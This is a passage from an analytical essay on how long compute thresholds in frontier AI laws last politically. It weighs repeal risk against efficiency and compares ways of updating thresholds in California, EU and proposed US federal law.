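The Dodd-Frank threshold fits the pattern less well, because it was changed even though most of the law lasted. Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency in 2010, which should have helped the law last. But Republicans controlled all three in 2018, and enough Democrats had come to dislike the $50 billion figure, the law's most contested number, for a bill changing it to get past a filibuster.

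*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) looked at federal programmes instead of laws. According to University of Chicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, it examined all 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003 and found high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations. These were more common when control of Congress passed from one party to the other. For example, eliminations spiked in the first year of the Reagan administration. Howell said the results contradict a common belief that programmes are almost immortal once enacted.

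These rates probably overstate the danger to a threshold. Most programmes need money from Congress every year, so opponents can stop one by refusing to renew its budget. A compute threshold in a statute stays in force if the legislature does nothing. But an agency that enforces it needs a budget, and a legislature could make the threshold ineffective by cutting that budget without changing the number.

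Amendment is also a poor measure of whether a threshold has failed. Congress amended the merger threshold in 2000, but the change mostly restored the coverage that inflation had altered.

### What carries over to AI

Maltzman and Shipan's results suggest that the existing state AI laws would last longer than a federal one. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their frontier laws, whereas a federal law passed in 2027 or 2028 would come from a divided government. But the study covers Congress, not state legislatures, and state laws could also be preempted.

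Their project also gives a reason why doubts about a law can be self-fulfilling. Companies that expect a legislature to repeal or revise a law have less reason to invest in complying with it, so they would save more from its repeal and have more reason to lobby for it. A developer that expected Congress to preempt California's rules might therefore do the minimum and lobby for preemption, whereas one that expected the rules to last would build compliance into its ordinary work.

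Money and tonnage are easier to measure than an AI model's capabilities, and easier to check than its training compute. Nobody disputed that SVB had more than $50 billion in assets, but outsiders can only estimate most models' training compute. A developer just above a compute threshold may be able to dispute how its compute was counted instead of asking a legislature to change the threshold. Poor measurement could help a threshold stay in law, because companies have less reason to campaign against a rule they can quietly avoid.

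A threshold can also fail when the measurement is accurate, as the air pollution case shows. Carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide are both measured in tons, but they do different kinds of harm, and a threshold that was sensible for sulphur dioxide was absurd for carbon dioxide. Similarly, training a model and using it to answer questions involve the same arithmetic operations. Counting both toward a 10^26 threshold written for training could bring in widely used models that no one considers dangerous. A legislature that wants to cover inference will probably need a separate threshold for it.

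AI also changes much faster than any of these fields. Indexing took 21 years to raise the merger threshold about 2.7-fold, while the largest training runs would grow by that much in about eight months on Epoch AI's median projection. Congress could leave the original merger threshold unchanged for 24 years because inflation distorted it slowly. A compute threshold could become equally distorted before a legislature finished debating an amendment, so legislatures may want someone else to adjust it between statutes.

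The bank threshold may become a closer parallel as AI spreads. In 2018 about two dozen banks stood to benefit from the higher threshold, and they had headquarters and branches in many states. Only a handful of developers have trained models with more than 10^26 operations, and most are in California. If hundreds of models exceed that threshold by 2030, their developers could, like the midsize banks, have enough local ties to win over legislators who would not vote to help the largest companies.

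These four cases don't give a reliable estimate of repeal risk for AI thresholds. They have existed for a combined total of about 120 years, and legislatures have changed them three times, not counting indexing, which is a rate of 2.5 per cent a year. The two newest have existed for a combined total of about 20 years and have been changed twice, a rate of 10 per cent a year. Leaving out the two older cases therefore quadruples the estimate, and there is no good reason to prefer either set, because all four were chosen for being well known. Thresholds become well known partly because people fight over them, so a random sample might contain many that nobody has tried to change.

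The same problem affects the direction of change. All three changes raised the threshold, but regulators sometimes lower thresholds too. In 2001 the EPA cut the amount of lead a factory could use each year before it had to report its releases, from 10,000 pounds or more to 100 pounds. In 2006 the agency relaxed the reporting rules for many other toxic chemicals by letting more factories use a short form, but Congress reversed that change in 2009.

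## How much efficiency is worth giving up for a threshold that lasts?

In the illustrative example, a threshold of 10^26 is worth $900 million a year and one of 10^26.5 is worth $700 million a year. Suppose a bill's sponsor can pass either one, but opponents are more likely to repeal the stricter threshold, 10^26. To choose between them, she has to know what each is worth over the whole time it stays in force.

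### What repeal risk costs

Let w be what a rule is worth each year, h its repeal risk, and r the discount rate, which measures how much less a benefit counts for each year of delay. A year from now the rule will have produced w, and with probability 1 − h it will still be in force and worth as much as it is today. If nothing follows repeal, its value V today is

V = [w + (1 − h)V] / (1 + r)

which simplifies to

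V = w / (r + h)

Suppose r is 5 per cent and, again for illustration, the repeal risk is 40 per cent for 10^26 and 10 per cent for 10^26.5. The stricter rule is then worth $900 million divided by 0.45, or $2.0 billion, and the weaker one $700 million divided by 0.15, or about $4.7 billion. The weaker rule is worth more unless the stricter one's repeal risk is below about 14 per cent.

A concession is worth making if it reduces r + h by a larger percentage than it reduces w. Here it reduces w by 22 per cent and r + h by 67 per cent. If the weaker rule's repeal risk were 30 per cent instead of 10, the two rules would be worth the same.

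Durability is worth less when the technology changes quickly. Suppose new training methods add 50 percentage points to each rule's yearly chance of becoming useless. The stricter rule is then worth about $950 million and the weaker one about $1.08 billion, so the weaker rule's advantage shrinks from $2.7 billion to $130 million. A sponsor who expects any number to be out of date within two years has little reason to give up efficiency for a rule that could last longer.

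Nobody has measured repeal risks for AI laws. By the start of December 2026, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois had existed for about two and a half years combined, and no legislature had repealed one. Even if each law had a 40 per cent risk of repeal per year, the chance of seeing no repeals in that time would be more than one in four.

Federal agencies offer a larger sample. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, reports that the US government has terminated close to 60 per cent of the agencies created since 1946. A constant 3 per cent annual risk of termination would eliminate about that share over 30 years. But agencies differ from thresholds, and their risk isn't constant, because terminations become much more common after power changes hands. The risk to a threshold might likewise be fairly low until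 an election and rise sharply just after it.

### What follows repeal

The calculation so far assumes that once opponents repeal a rule, no other rule ever replaces it. If F is the value of whatever comes next, the formula becomes

V = (w + hF) / (r + h)

Suppose repeal of the stricter rule leads straight to the weaker one, so that F is $4.7 billion. Starting with the stricter rule is then worth about $6.1 billion, more than starting with the weaker one. The sponsor gets $900 million a year while the stricter rule lasts, and then gets the law she would otherwise have started with.

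| What follows repeal of 10^26 | Value of starting with 10^26 | Value of starting with 10^26.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.0 billion | $4.7 billion |
| An even chance of 10^26.5 or nothing | $4.1 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 10^26.5 | $6.1 billion | $4.7 billion |

The two choices are equal when F is $3.0 billion. F would have that value if, for example, the weaker rule had a 64 per cent chance of following at once, or if it were certain to follow after about nine years.

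The five legislators in the earlier example would raise the strict threshold to 10^26.5 instead of abolishing it, because only Evans would rather have no rule. If Evans chaired the committee, he could weaken the rule further by proposing 10^27, which Clark and Davis like at least as much as 10^26.

Congress raised its threshold for bank supervision and the EU raised its threshold for sustainability reporting, but both kept the underlying requirements. The EU's new threshold probably covers fewer companies than the older, more modest directive did, so an ambitious law can lead to a weaker one than its sponsors could have had from the start. After President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, no federal threshold replaced the one it contained.

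California is a more encouraging case. The governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, a much lighter bill by the same sponsor. Leicht writes in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that opponents of AI regulation "ultimately shrugged and accepted SB-53".

Unlike a repealed law, a vetoed bill never protects anyone. Suppose the sponsor tries for a threshold of 10^26 and, if she fails, gets a weaker one of 10^26.5 a year later. The delay costs about $220 million. If the weaker rule would also replace the stricter one after a repeal, the attempt is worthwhile if it has at least a 13 per cent chance of success. If nothing would replace the stricter rule, she does better if her bill fails, because passing it is worth $2.0 billion, while failing and getting the weaker rule a year later is worth $4.4 billion.

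It's hard to say whether SB 1047 helped SB 53. The fight over the first bill may have made the second look moderate, and the veto led the governor to commission the expert report that favoured disclosure. But a disclosure bill might have passed in 2024 if Wiener had started with one, in which case SB 1047 delayed California's law by a year. In Utah, a modest bill failed in 2026, and nothing has replaced it yet.

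### Inefficiency on purpose

Political scientists have long argued that legislators accept clumsy laws to make them last. The best-known version of this argument is Terry Moe's 1989 chapter on American agencies. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on the chapter, Moe saw three main reasons why agencies work badly. First, the winners of a political fight know they may lose the next one, so they choose designs they "would never favor on technical grounds alone", with detailed rules that will also bind their successors. Second, the losers often have enough power to demand concessions, and they ask for appeals, delays and reviews that stop the agency from doing its job. Third, presidents add their own controls to the legislature's design.

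It can be hard to tell whether a clumsy provision came from a law's supporters or its opponents. California's legislature removed the attorney general's power to adjust a definition in SB 53. Supporters could have wanted this to prevent a future attorney general from narrowing the law, and opponents could have wanted it to prevent one from widening it. The change came with several concessions to opponents, which suggests it was also a concession.

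Lewis describes Moe's reasoning in terms that match the formula above. Interest groups value a policy less if they expect it to be short-lived, so politicians get less credit for passing it. But Lewis also points out that if an election brings in a majority that wants to repeal the policy, that majority can also repeal the provisions that protect it.

Even so, Lewis found that agencies with protection from presidential control last longer. He attributes this to their policies staying closer to what the median member of Congress wants, which gives Congress less reason to abolish them. If thresholds work the same way, which is an inference, moving the threshold from 10^26 toward the number the median legislator prefers would do more to make it last than careful drafting would.

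Acemoglu and Robinson (2013), in *Economics versus Politics*, make a more general argument for departing from the efficient policy. In their two-period model, today's policy affects who has power tomorrow, and those people choose tomorrow's policy. Someone who ignored politics would adjust today's policy until a small further change brought no gain today. Someone who took politics into account would continue until

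A + (B × C × D) = 0

Here A is the gain today from a small change in today's policy, and B is the gain from a small change in tomorrow's policy. C is how far a shift in power would move tomorrow's policy, and D is how far today's change would shift power. If B, C and D are all nonzero, the best policy today is not the efficient one.

Their main example is trade unions. Unions raise wages above the market level, which economists usually regard as inefficient, and higher wages are a major reason workers join. But unions also helped bring democracy to countries such as Poland, South Africa and Brazil. A government that weakened them to make the labour market more efficient might lose more through worse politics than it gained.

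The equation also suggests that, if harm rises smoothly with compute, raising the threshold slightly above its efficient level loses almost nothing, because the benefit of covering a model right at that level only equals the cost. A small increase is therefore worth making if it reduces the risk of repeal at all. A large increase needs a much bigger political benefit, because each further model it drops is more dangerous than the last.

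Acemoglu and Robinson say their mechanisms are mainly illustrative and don't recommend a general bias against efficient policies. They are most wary of reforms that strengthen already dominant groups. By that reasoning, a licence that protected the largest developers from competition could be a mistake even if it passed a cost-benefit test. An exemption that kept smaller rivals in business might be worth some loss of safety, provided those rivals didn't campaign against the law.

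### What the actual compromises leave out

Lawmakers and researchers have adopted or proposed several ways to reduce opposition other than raising the compute threshold. Each exempts different companies and leaves out different risks.

| Compromise | Who is exempt | Main risk left out | Whose opposition should fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue floor | Developers with low revenue | A dangerous model from a small or pre-commercial laboratory | Startups and their investors |
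| Entity threshold based on spending | Developers that spend less | Dangerous models that are cheap to build | Startups and universities |
| Graded duties | Mid-sized developers, from the heaviest duties | Problems that only an audit would find | Mid-sized developers |
| Disclosure instead of licensing | Everyone, from prior approval | A dangerous model with a poor but honest safety plan | Most developers |
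| Delay until compliance is cheap | Everyone, until then | Harm that comes first | Small developers and people who fear early regulation |

Exempting small companies through a revenue floor can cost much less than raising the compute threshold. Suppose four of the 20 illustrative models between 10^26 and 10^26.5 come from small companies. Exempting them costs $40 million a year, while raising the threshold to 10^26.5 costs $200 million. With the exemption, the law would be worth $860 million a year, so it would beat the higher threshold if the exemption brought the risk of repeal below about 13 per cent. But if the four exempt models were all above 10^26.5, the exemption would cost $280 million a year, more than raising the threshold.

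The second possibility is realistic. Winter and Bullock (2026) write in *Radical Optionality* that the legislature probably added the $100 million cost test to SB 1047 to reassure startups. Within months, the Chinese firm DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure omits earlier experiments, but R1 still showed that a developer could get close to the frontier while spending far less than the bill's minimum. Its success doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

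### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would replace the compute threshold with one based on how much a company spends. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration.

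Training compute is becoming harder to define. A statute would have to specify whether to count a training run that failed and restarted, or the computation a developer used to generate artificial training data. If a model kept learning after its release, the statute might also have to count the computation used to run the model. States could answer these questions differently, so a model could be above a threshold of 10^26 operations in one state and below it in another. A threshold based on a company's annual spending would raise fewer such questions.

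An entity threshold can also cover risks that don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below any compute threshold. So although this design gives up some protection by exempting smaller developers, it can add some by letting regulators require more of large ones.

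Ball and Ramakrishnan expect an entity threshold to need fewer updates, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. If so, the threshold might also last longer, since every update gives opponents a chance to weaken the law. But a dollar threshold can also become outdated. If AI spending keeps growing, a $1 billion threshold will cover companies well behind the leaders.

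A company could try to evade the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Banking regulators already deal with this by treating companies under common control as one, and there are so few frontier developers that evasion would be easy to spot. Ball and Ramakrishnan take another objection more seriously. If models far behind the frontier became able to help people make biological weapons, a rule for the biggest spenders would miss those models. They admit they don't have a very good answer, though they would invest heavily in society's defences.

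### Lighter duties

Graded duties look like the best trade-off in the illustrative example. Suppose an audit costs $10 million per model, while disclosure costs $2 million and avoids half as much harm. A law could require disclosure above 10^26 and audits only above 10^26.5, where Clark and Davis want the threshold. This law would be worth $860 million a year, only $40 million less than auditing every model above 10^26. Extending disclosure down to 10^25.5 would recover the $40 million, but it would also give developers 40 new reasons to complain.

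This kind of compromise wins over mid-sized developers, but the largest developers, which have the most money to spend on lobbying, would still face audits. A legislature that needs their support has to lighten their duty too, as American legislatures have done by choosing disclosure over licensing. Winter and Bullock think disclosure and reporting cost companies very little. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. None of the AI companies it would have covered objected to the basic idea.

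Before the 2026 midterm elections, Leicht went further and proposed that Congress override some state AI laws in return for narrow federal rules on frontier safety. He expected voters' worries about jobs and children to crowd out frontier safety, leaving its supporters with a worse deal later. He also thought that putting SB 53 into federal law wouldn't be enough, and suggested adding light testing before release or a minimal entity-based rule. So far the elections seem to have had the opposite effect, since the Democratic sponsor of the main House bill has asked for more protection for state laws. But Congress hasn't passed anything yet, so it's too early to say that waiting led to a better deal.

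### Waiting until compliance is cheap

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose passing a law now but having its duties take effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. They call this condition an automatability trigger.

Their sample law would penalise the unauthorised export of models that make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Testing a model for this currently requires human experts, whom a small company may be unable to afford. The law would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could do the job. The test would need false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1 per cent each, cost no more than $10,000 per model and be available to every covered company on fair terms.

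Dangerous models may be rare, so even a test with a 1 per cent error rate could flag more harmless models than dangerous ones. If developers tested 1,000 models and five were dangerous, the test could flag about ten harmless models along with the five. The sample law therefore also requires the test to produce a readable summary that a person can review.

Cheaper compliance could make a law much more valuable. If automation cut the cost in the illustrative example from $10 million to $1 million per model, the best threshold would fall to 10^25, and the law would be worth $1.43 billion a year. But society would forgo $900 million for every year it waited for cheaper compliance without a law. A legislature could avoid most of that loss by applying the 10^26 threshold immediately and using the trigger only to extend the law to smaller models.

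O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous capabilities could arrive before compliance becomes cheap. They also list burdens that software can't remove, such as guarding a data centre or waiting six months before releasing a model. The law would also be politically vulnerable, because a Secretary who opposed it could keep it from ever taking effect by declining to find any test good enough, even if Congress hadn't repealed it.

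The proposal's main political strength is that it may appeal to both sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI. O'Keefe and Frazier place themselves on opposite sides of that debate. The proposal limits the cost of regulation for people who think it is premature, while giving those who want regulation a law that needs no further vote.

### When a weak rule makes things worse

A weak rule might do more harm than no rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer, which builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a use such as medical screening. Either can pay to make the product safer, and each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. They share the revenue, which rises with safety. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for one or both.

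In their simplest example, the finished product has a safety level of 0.5 without any rule. If the two companies split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25. Suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, just below its current level. The developer can now contribute nothing, because the specialist will have to reach 0.49 alone. Safety falls slightly, the developer's profit rises by about 30 per cent, and the specialist's almost disappears. With the same numbers, a minimum just above 0.375 would reduce safety by almost a quarter.

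Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, there is always some weak minimum that backfires if it applies only to the specialist and the two companies share revenue. Rules for both companies can have the opposite effect. Requiring a minimum of 0.5 from the developer and 1.0 from the finished product doubles safety and raises both companies' profits by a third. Each company would invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the rules ensure that both do.

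The model deals with who must comply and how strict the standard is, not with compute thresholds. Frontier AI laws apply to general-purpose developers, so raising a threshold from 10^26 to 10^26.5 would not weaken them in the way that backfires in the theorem. A compromise exempting those developers and regulating only the hospitals and banks that use their AI models would be much closer to the case in the theorem.

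The model also assumes that customers pay for safety and that the regulator can measure it and enforce a minimum. Disclosure laws set no minimum, so the theorem doesn't imply that they make models less safe. And if companies earn nothing from preventing a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people, they may provide little safety even without a rule, so there is less for a weak rule to reduce.

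### Durable mistakes

The repeal-risk formula assumes that repeal has nothing to do with how well a rule works, but a legislature may repeal a rule because it works badly. Suppose the sponsor thinks the harm figures in the illustrative example are equally likely to be right or ten times too high. If they are too high, a threshold of 10^26 loses $180 million a year instead of gaining $900 million, so its average value across the two cases is $360 million a year.

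The rule would be worth $7.2 billion if it could never be changed, but $8.9 billion if the legislature learned after a year whether it was harmful and repealed it only if it was. So a high repeal risk is not always a defect. It matters whether legislators repeal a law because of new evidence or because its opponents have gained power, and we can't tell these cases apart from a single number for h.

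Because of this kind of uncertainty, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid strict AI rules for now and invest in their ability to regulate later. They think AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years, but nobody knows what it will be able to do or which rules will help. They also argue that early rules often miss their target and are hard to remove. One example they give is a 1992 US law on home audio recording, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

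In the meantime, they would have developers publish some information and report more sensitive details to a secure federal office. They would also add independent audits, protect employees who report dangers and expand government testing. They would spend almost any amount of public money on this, because even a 5 per cent chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost.

In practice this looks a lot like choosing the weaker rule, which scores well under the formula because it is likely to last. Winter and Bullock instead favour light rules because they help governments learn without committing them to a policy they may regret. They also argue that light rules are more politically feasible, since California and New York have passed transparency laws, while a ban on building data centres or developing frontier AI has no realistic chance in the near future.

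The strategy works only if governments can act once they know what to do. If Callander is right that an industry's political power grows along with lawmakers' knowledge, developers may be able to block a stricter law by the time the evidence for it is clear. Even a well-informed agency would still need the legislature's votes. It would also need a budget every year, so the investment in expertise also risks repeal.

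Winter and Bullock suggest a rule that takes effect only if a stated event occurs. A legislature could vote now for licensing that would begin only if, for example, tests showed that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Legislators would have to agree in advance on what evidence would count, and a developer might avoid running tests that could trigger the rule. But the vote might be easier to win than one for immediate licensing, because legislators who doubt that AI is dangerous would expect the rule never to take effect.

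## Who should be able to change the threshold after enactment?

When a legislature writes a threshold of 10^26 into a law, it also decides, sometimes without much debate, who may change it later. Only another law can change the threshold unless the original law gives someone else that power. Nobody has measured how well the alternatives work for AI, so the entries below are judgments based on the voting models and on thresholds in other fields.

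| Design | Speed | Exposure to lobbying | Repeal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number in statute | Slow | Mainly when someone proposes an amendment | Low while a minority can block changes |
| Automatic index | Immediate | Mainly when legislators choose the formula | Low at first, higher if the index brings in new companies |
| Definition relative to the best models | Immediate on paper, slower in practice | Over which tests count | Low, but a lax regulator can empty it |
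| Agency power | Months to years | Constant | Low for the statute, but the agency can empty it |
| Expert recommendations | As slow as a statute | On the experts, then on the legislature | Same as a fixed number |
| Sunset clause | On a set date | Intense before each expiry | High, because inaction ends the law |
| Private certifiers | Fast for tests, but can't change who is covered | Through the choice and payment of certifiers | Low if the scheme is voluntary |

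### Updating clauses in current laws and bills

For SB 53, California uses expert recommendations from the Department of Technology's yearly reassessment. The first is due in January 2027, so the arrangement is still untested. Advice could help most when legislators agree that the threshold is wrong but can't agree on a new one. It can't help much when a minority large enough to block a change prefers the outdated threshold, as Clark and Davis did after a year of drift.

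The EU gives this power to an agency, the European Commission, which can raise or lower the compute threshold under Article 51(3). The Commission's text of the Act, current to 27 July 2026, still sets it at 10^25. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. At that time, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

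The delay does less harm in the EU than it would in California, because developers can rebut the presumption at 10^25 and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. Even a regulator with the power to update the threshold may not use it. Leaving the number alone may also have a benefit, since developers plan large training runs well in advance and want to know which rules will apply.

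Congress is considering a more limited power. Section 3 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise, but not lower, the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. She would have to review them at least every two years and publish her reasons, and an increase would take effect at least 180 days after she issued it.

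That limit fits badly with the instructions that accompany it. The Under Secretary would have to aim for thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others. She would also have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which make smaller models more dangerous. If she concluded from those advances that 10^26 had become too high, she could not lower it.

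Letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it has a political advantage, because developers below the threshold know that only Congress can extend the law to them. This limit may have made the bill easier to support, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. But nothing in the public record shows why the drafters included the limit.

### A fixed number against a biased agency

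Suppose an agency can set the threshold in the illustrative example but always sets it half a power of ten too high, perhaps because developers lobby it constantly. The alternative is a statute that fixes the threshold at 10^26. As before, training methods improve while the number of models of each size stays the same. The table shows how much society loses each year compared with the best threshold.

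| Improvement in efficiency | Best threshold | Loss with fixed statute | Loss with biased agency | Loss if that agency can only raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | $0 | $200m | $200m |
| Half a power of ten | 10^25.5 | $400m | $400m | $1.8bn |
| A full power of ten | 10^25 | $3.4bn | $600m | At least $4.8bn |

At first, the statute's threshold of 10^26 is ideal, and the agency wastes $200 million a year by choosing 10^26.5. Once the ideal threshold has fallen by half a power of ten, the agency has moved to 10^26, so the two designs give the same result. Once it has fallen by a full power of ten, the agency has moved to 10^25.5 and misses only the 60 models in the lowest band. The statute misses those 60 and the 40 much more dangerous models just below 10^26.

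Delegating to this agency is therefore worthwhile only once drift is large. Drift would become large enough in a little over a year if efficiency triples every year. If it took ten years, a legislature would have plenty of time to amend the statute itself and could do better without the agency.

The size of the agency's bias matters less than whether the agency adjusts the threshold as the technology changes. An agency that may only raise the threshold gets stuck at 10^26.5, where it does worse than the statute in every row. Even an unbiased agency under that restriction could do no better than the statute in this example, because the best threshold only falls.

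The result would be different if the best threshold rose, for example because society's defences improved or compliance became more expensive. A power to raise the threshold would then avoid the need for a vote. Such a power is also more useful for revenue and spending thresholds, which inflation gradually lowers in real terms, than for compute thresholds.

The statute would look better here if the legislature amended it. But after a shift of a full power of ten, Clark would propose 10^25.5, the same threshold the biased agency would set. A legislature chaired by Clark therefore does better than this agency only if it acts sooner, and under the four-vote rule it wouldn't act in the first year.

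### The power to update is also the power to weaken

The agency in the example always leans the same way, but a real agency's leaders can change after an election. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that legislators use procedure to keep some control over agencies. A law can require an agency to announce its plans, hear objections, weigh certain factors and publish its reasons. The law's supporters then learn about an unwelcome change while they can still fight it. The FRONTIER Act's updating clause includes most of these requirements.

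Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed out in a 1989 commentary that the legislature itself changes. An agency that responds closely to legislators will respond to the winners of the next election, including those who want to undo the law. Making the agency independent protects the original bargain from new legislators, but leaves it freer to follow its own preferences. A legislature can usually reduce one of these dangers only by accepting more of the other.

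If changing the statute takes four of the five legislators' votes, a threshold of 10^26 is safe, because Clark, Davis and Evans are one vote short of raising it to 10^26.5. But if an agency sets the threshold and a simple majority controls its budget, the same three members could threaten to cut the budget unless the agency chose 10^26.5. They would then get the threshold they wanted without amending the law.

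Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, so a new president could soon have a new person in charge of the thresholds. If an Under Secretary raised the compute threshold to 10^27, a successor who disagreed would apparently need Congress to lower it, because the bill authorises only increases.

Whether a fixed statute is the better choice depends on how likely such weakening is. Suppose that, after a tenfold improvement, covering each model above 10^26 avoids $80 million of harm. The fixed statute is then worth $2.1 billion a year and the biased agency's threshold $4.9 billion, so the agency does better on average unless there is more than a 57 per cent chance that its leaders have exempted everyone. After only about a threefold improvement, both are worth $2.1 billion, so even a small chance of such an exemption favours the statute.

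Detailed instructions may not prevent this. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models a government that sets up safeguards, automates some of its decisions with AI, then hands the system to a successor who may be hostile to democracy. In the model, clear, standardised rules make open violations easier to catch, but they also let the successor learn exactly what will pass review. Beyond some point, more standardisation can therefore increase the danger.

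Peterson writes about governments' own use of AI, so his argument applies to thresholds only by analogy. An Under Secretary who wanted to exempt most developers could go through the FRONTIER Act's list of factors, cite inflation and the rising cost of training, and write a decision that looked careful. Vaguer instructions wouldn't obviously be safer, because a court would have less to compare the decision with. Peterson doesn't recommend giving up on clear rules either. His argument suggests judging an updating clause partly by how its drafters' opponents could use it.

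Inaction may be the more common problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) describes how American rulemaking has accumulated so many procedures and legal risks that agencies often avoid it and issue informal guidance instead. If a rule took a year to write and another 180 days to take effect, and efficiency tripled annually, efficiency would improve about fivefold before the rule applied. The procedures that McCubbins, Noll and Weingast see as protection against wayward agencies also cause delays when an agency is conscientious.

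Dickinson concludes that lawmakers should mostly rely on general law, such as the right to sue for harm, which courts can apply to any technology. This approach needs no threshold, but it works less well for catastrophes, because courts usually act after the harm and the developer may be unable to pay for it.

### How much a legislature may delegate

American courts let Congress delegate decisions if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test that dates from 1928. The Supreme Court last struck down statutes for delegating too much in the 1930s. In 2025 it voted six to three to uphold the Federal Communications Commission's power to set the charges that fund phone and internet subsidies. An instruction to cover the developers that present catastrophic risk and no others looks specific enough to pass, although no court has considered one.

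An agency also has to stay within the power Congress gives it. In the Clean Air Act case, the Supreme Court refused to let an agency replace numbers that Congress had written into the statute. Since 2024, courts have stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. An agency that wanted to lower an AI threshold would therefore be wise to wait for explicit permission from Congress.

Mark (2025) argues in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that a licensing law would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because the government can't take that interest away without a fair procedure. This could matter if an agency lowered a licensing threshold during a developer's training run. Mark offers the analysis as a starting point. A duty to publish documents would raise the same problem in a much milder form.

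In the EU, the treaties let the Commission amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law. Changing the 10^25 threshold seems to qualify, since it only creates a presumption. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. They can extend that period to six months. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make changes.

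This reverses the usual advantage of people who want to block a change, because Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, and the Council only by a qualified majority of governments. In the example, an amendment took four votes, so developers could keep an outdated statute in place by persuading Davis alone. If an agency's change stood unless three members objected, persuading Davis would give the developers only two votes, his and Evans's.

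Congress can't copy this arrangement because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one chamber may not cancel an agency's decision by itself. Congress can overturn a recent rule by simple majorities in both chambers, without a filibuster in the Senate, but the president can veto the resolution. Presidents rarely want to overturn their own officials' rules, so this check works mainly soon after the presidency changes hands.

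### Numbers that change automatically

An automatic index adjusts a threshold without action by an official or a vote by legislators. Congress indexed the merger threshold to national output, which government economists publish for other purposes and merging companies can't influence. None of the frontier AI laws indexes its compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act lists inflation among the factors the Under Secretary must consider, but changing the threshold would still require a rule.

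No official statistic measures how much training methods have improved, so a law could instead divide its threshold by 2.8 each year, the central estimate of annual progress between 2012 and 2023. If the true rate were at either end of that estimate's range, the threshold would be off by a factor of about three after roughly 1.8 to 2.6 years, compared with eight months to two years for a threshold that never changed. Automatic reductions would therefore keep the threshold accurate for longer, but someone would still have to correct them.

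An index can also set a threshold that the legislature would never vote for. After half an order of magnitude of improvement, an accurate index would lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25.5. The change would gain $400 million a year, but Clark and Davis wouldn't vote for it. They and Evans would prefer to return to 10^26, but they have three votes and need four. Under simple majority rule, three votes would be enough to reverse the change.

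Clark and Davis might agree to such an index at the outset if the alternative were no law, since 10^25.5 would still be closer to what they wanted. Developers would more readily accept an index that raised the threshold as the largest training runs grew. But in this example, that index would do more harm than a fixed threshold, because the dangerous models are getting smaller.

A definition based on the most advanced models also changes without a vote, as under Article 3(64) of the EU Act. But someone has to decide which models are the most advanced and how close another model comes to them. Lobbying then moves to the choice of tests, which attracts less public attention than a number in a statute. A regulator could also weaken the rule without changing its text, by accepting weak evidence that a model lags behind.

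Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly, in consultation with companies. Unlike a relative definition, this one would still cover a dangerous model after better ones appeared. The center would need the companies' technical knowledge, but the companies would also have a stake in the definition. If the center published its tests and its reasons for choosing them, outsiders could at least check the result.

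### Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

A sunset clause ends a law on a stated date unless the legislature renews it. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier recommends such clauses because they stop outdated rules from becoming permanent. He wants the law to specify in advance how legislators will judge it and to fund independent evaluators. He also warns that supporters may promise a serious review to win votes and not deliver it, and that companies may hesitate to invest in complying with a law that could soon expire.

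A sunset clause in the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have ended the bill's transparency and audit duties, and its broadest limits on state laws, after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act has no such clause.

An expiry date can remove much of a good law's value. Suppose the illustrative law is worth $900 million a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, it would be worth $18 billion in total if there were no risk of repeal or expiry. If it instead expires every three years unless Congress renews it, and the chance of renewal is 70 per cent each time, it is worth about $6.2 billion. A permanent law with a repeal risk of about 9.5 per cent a year would be worth the same.

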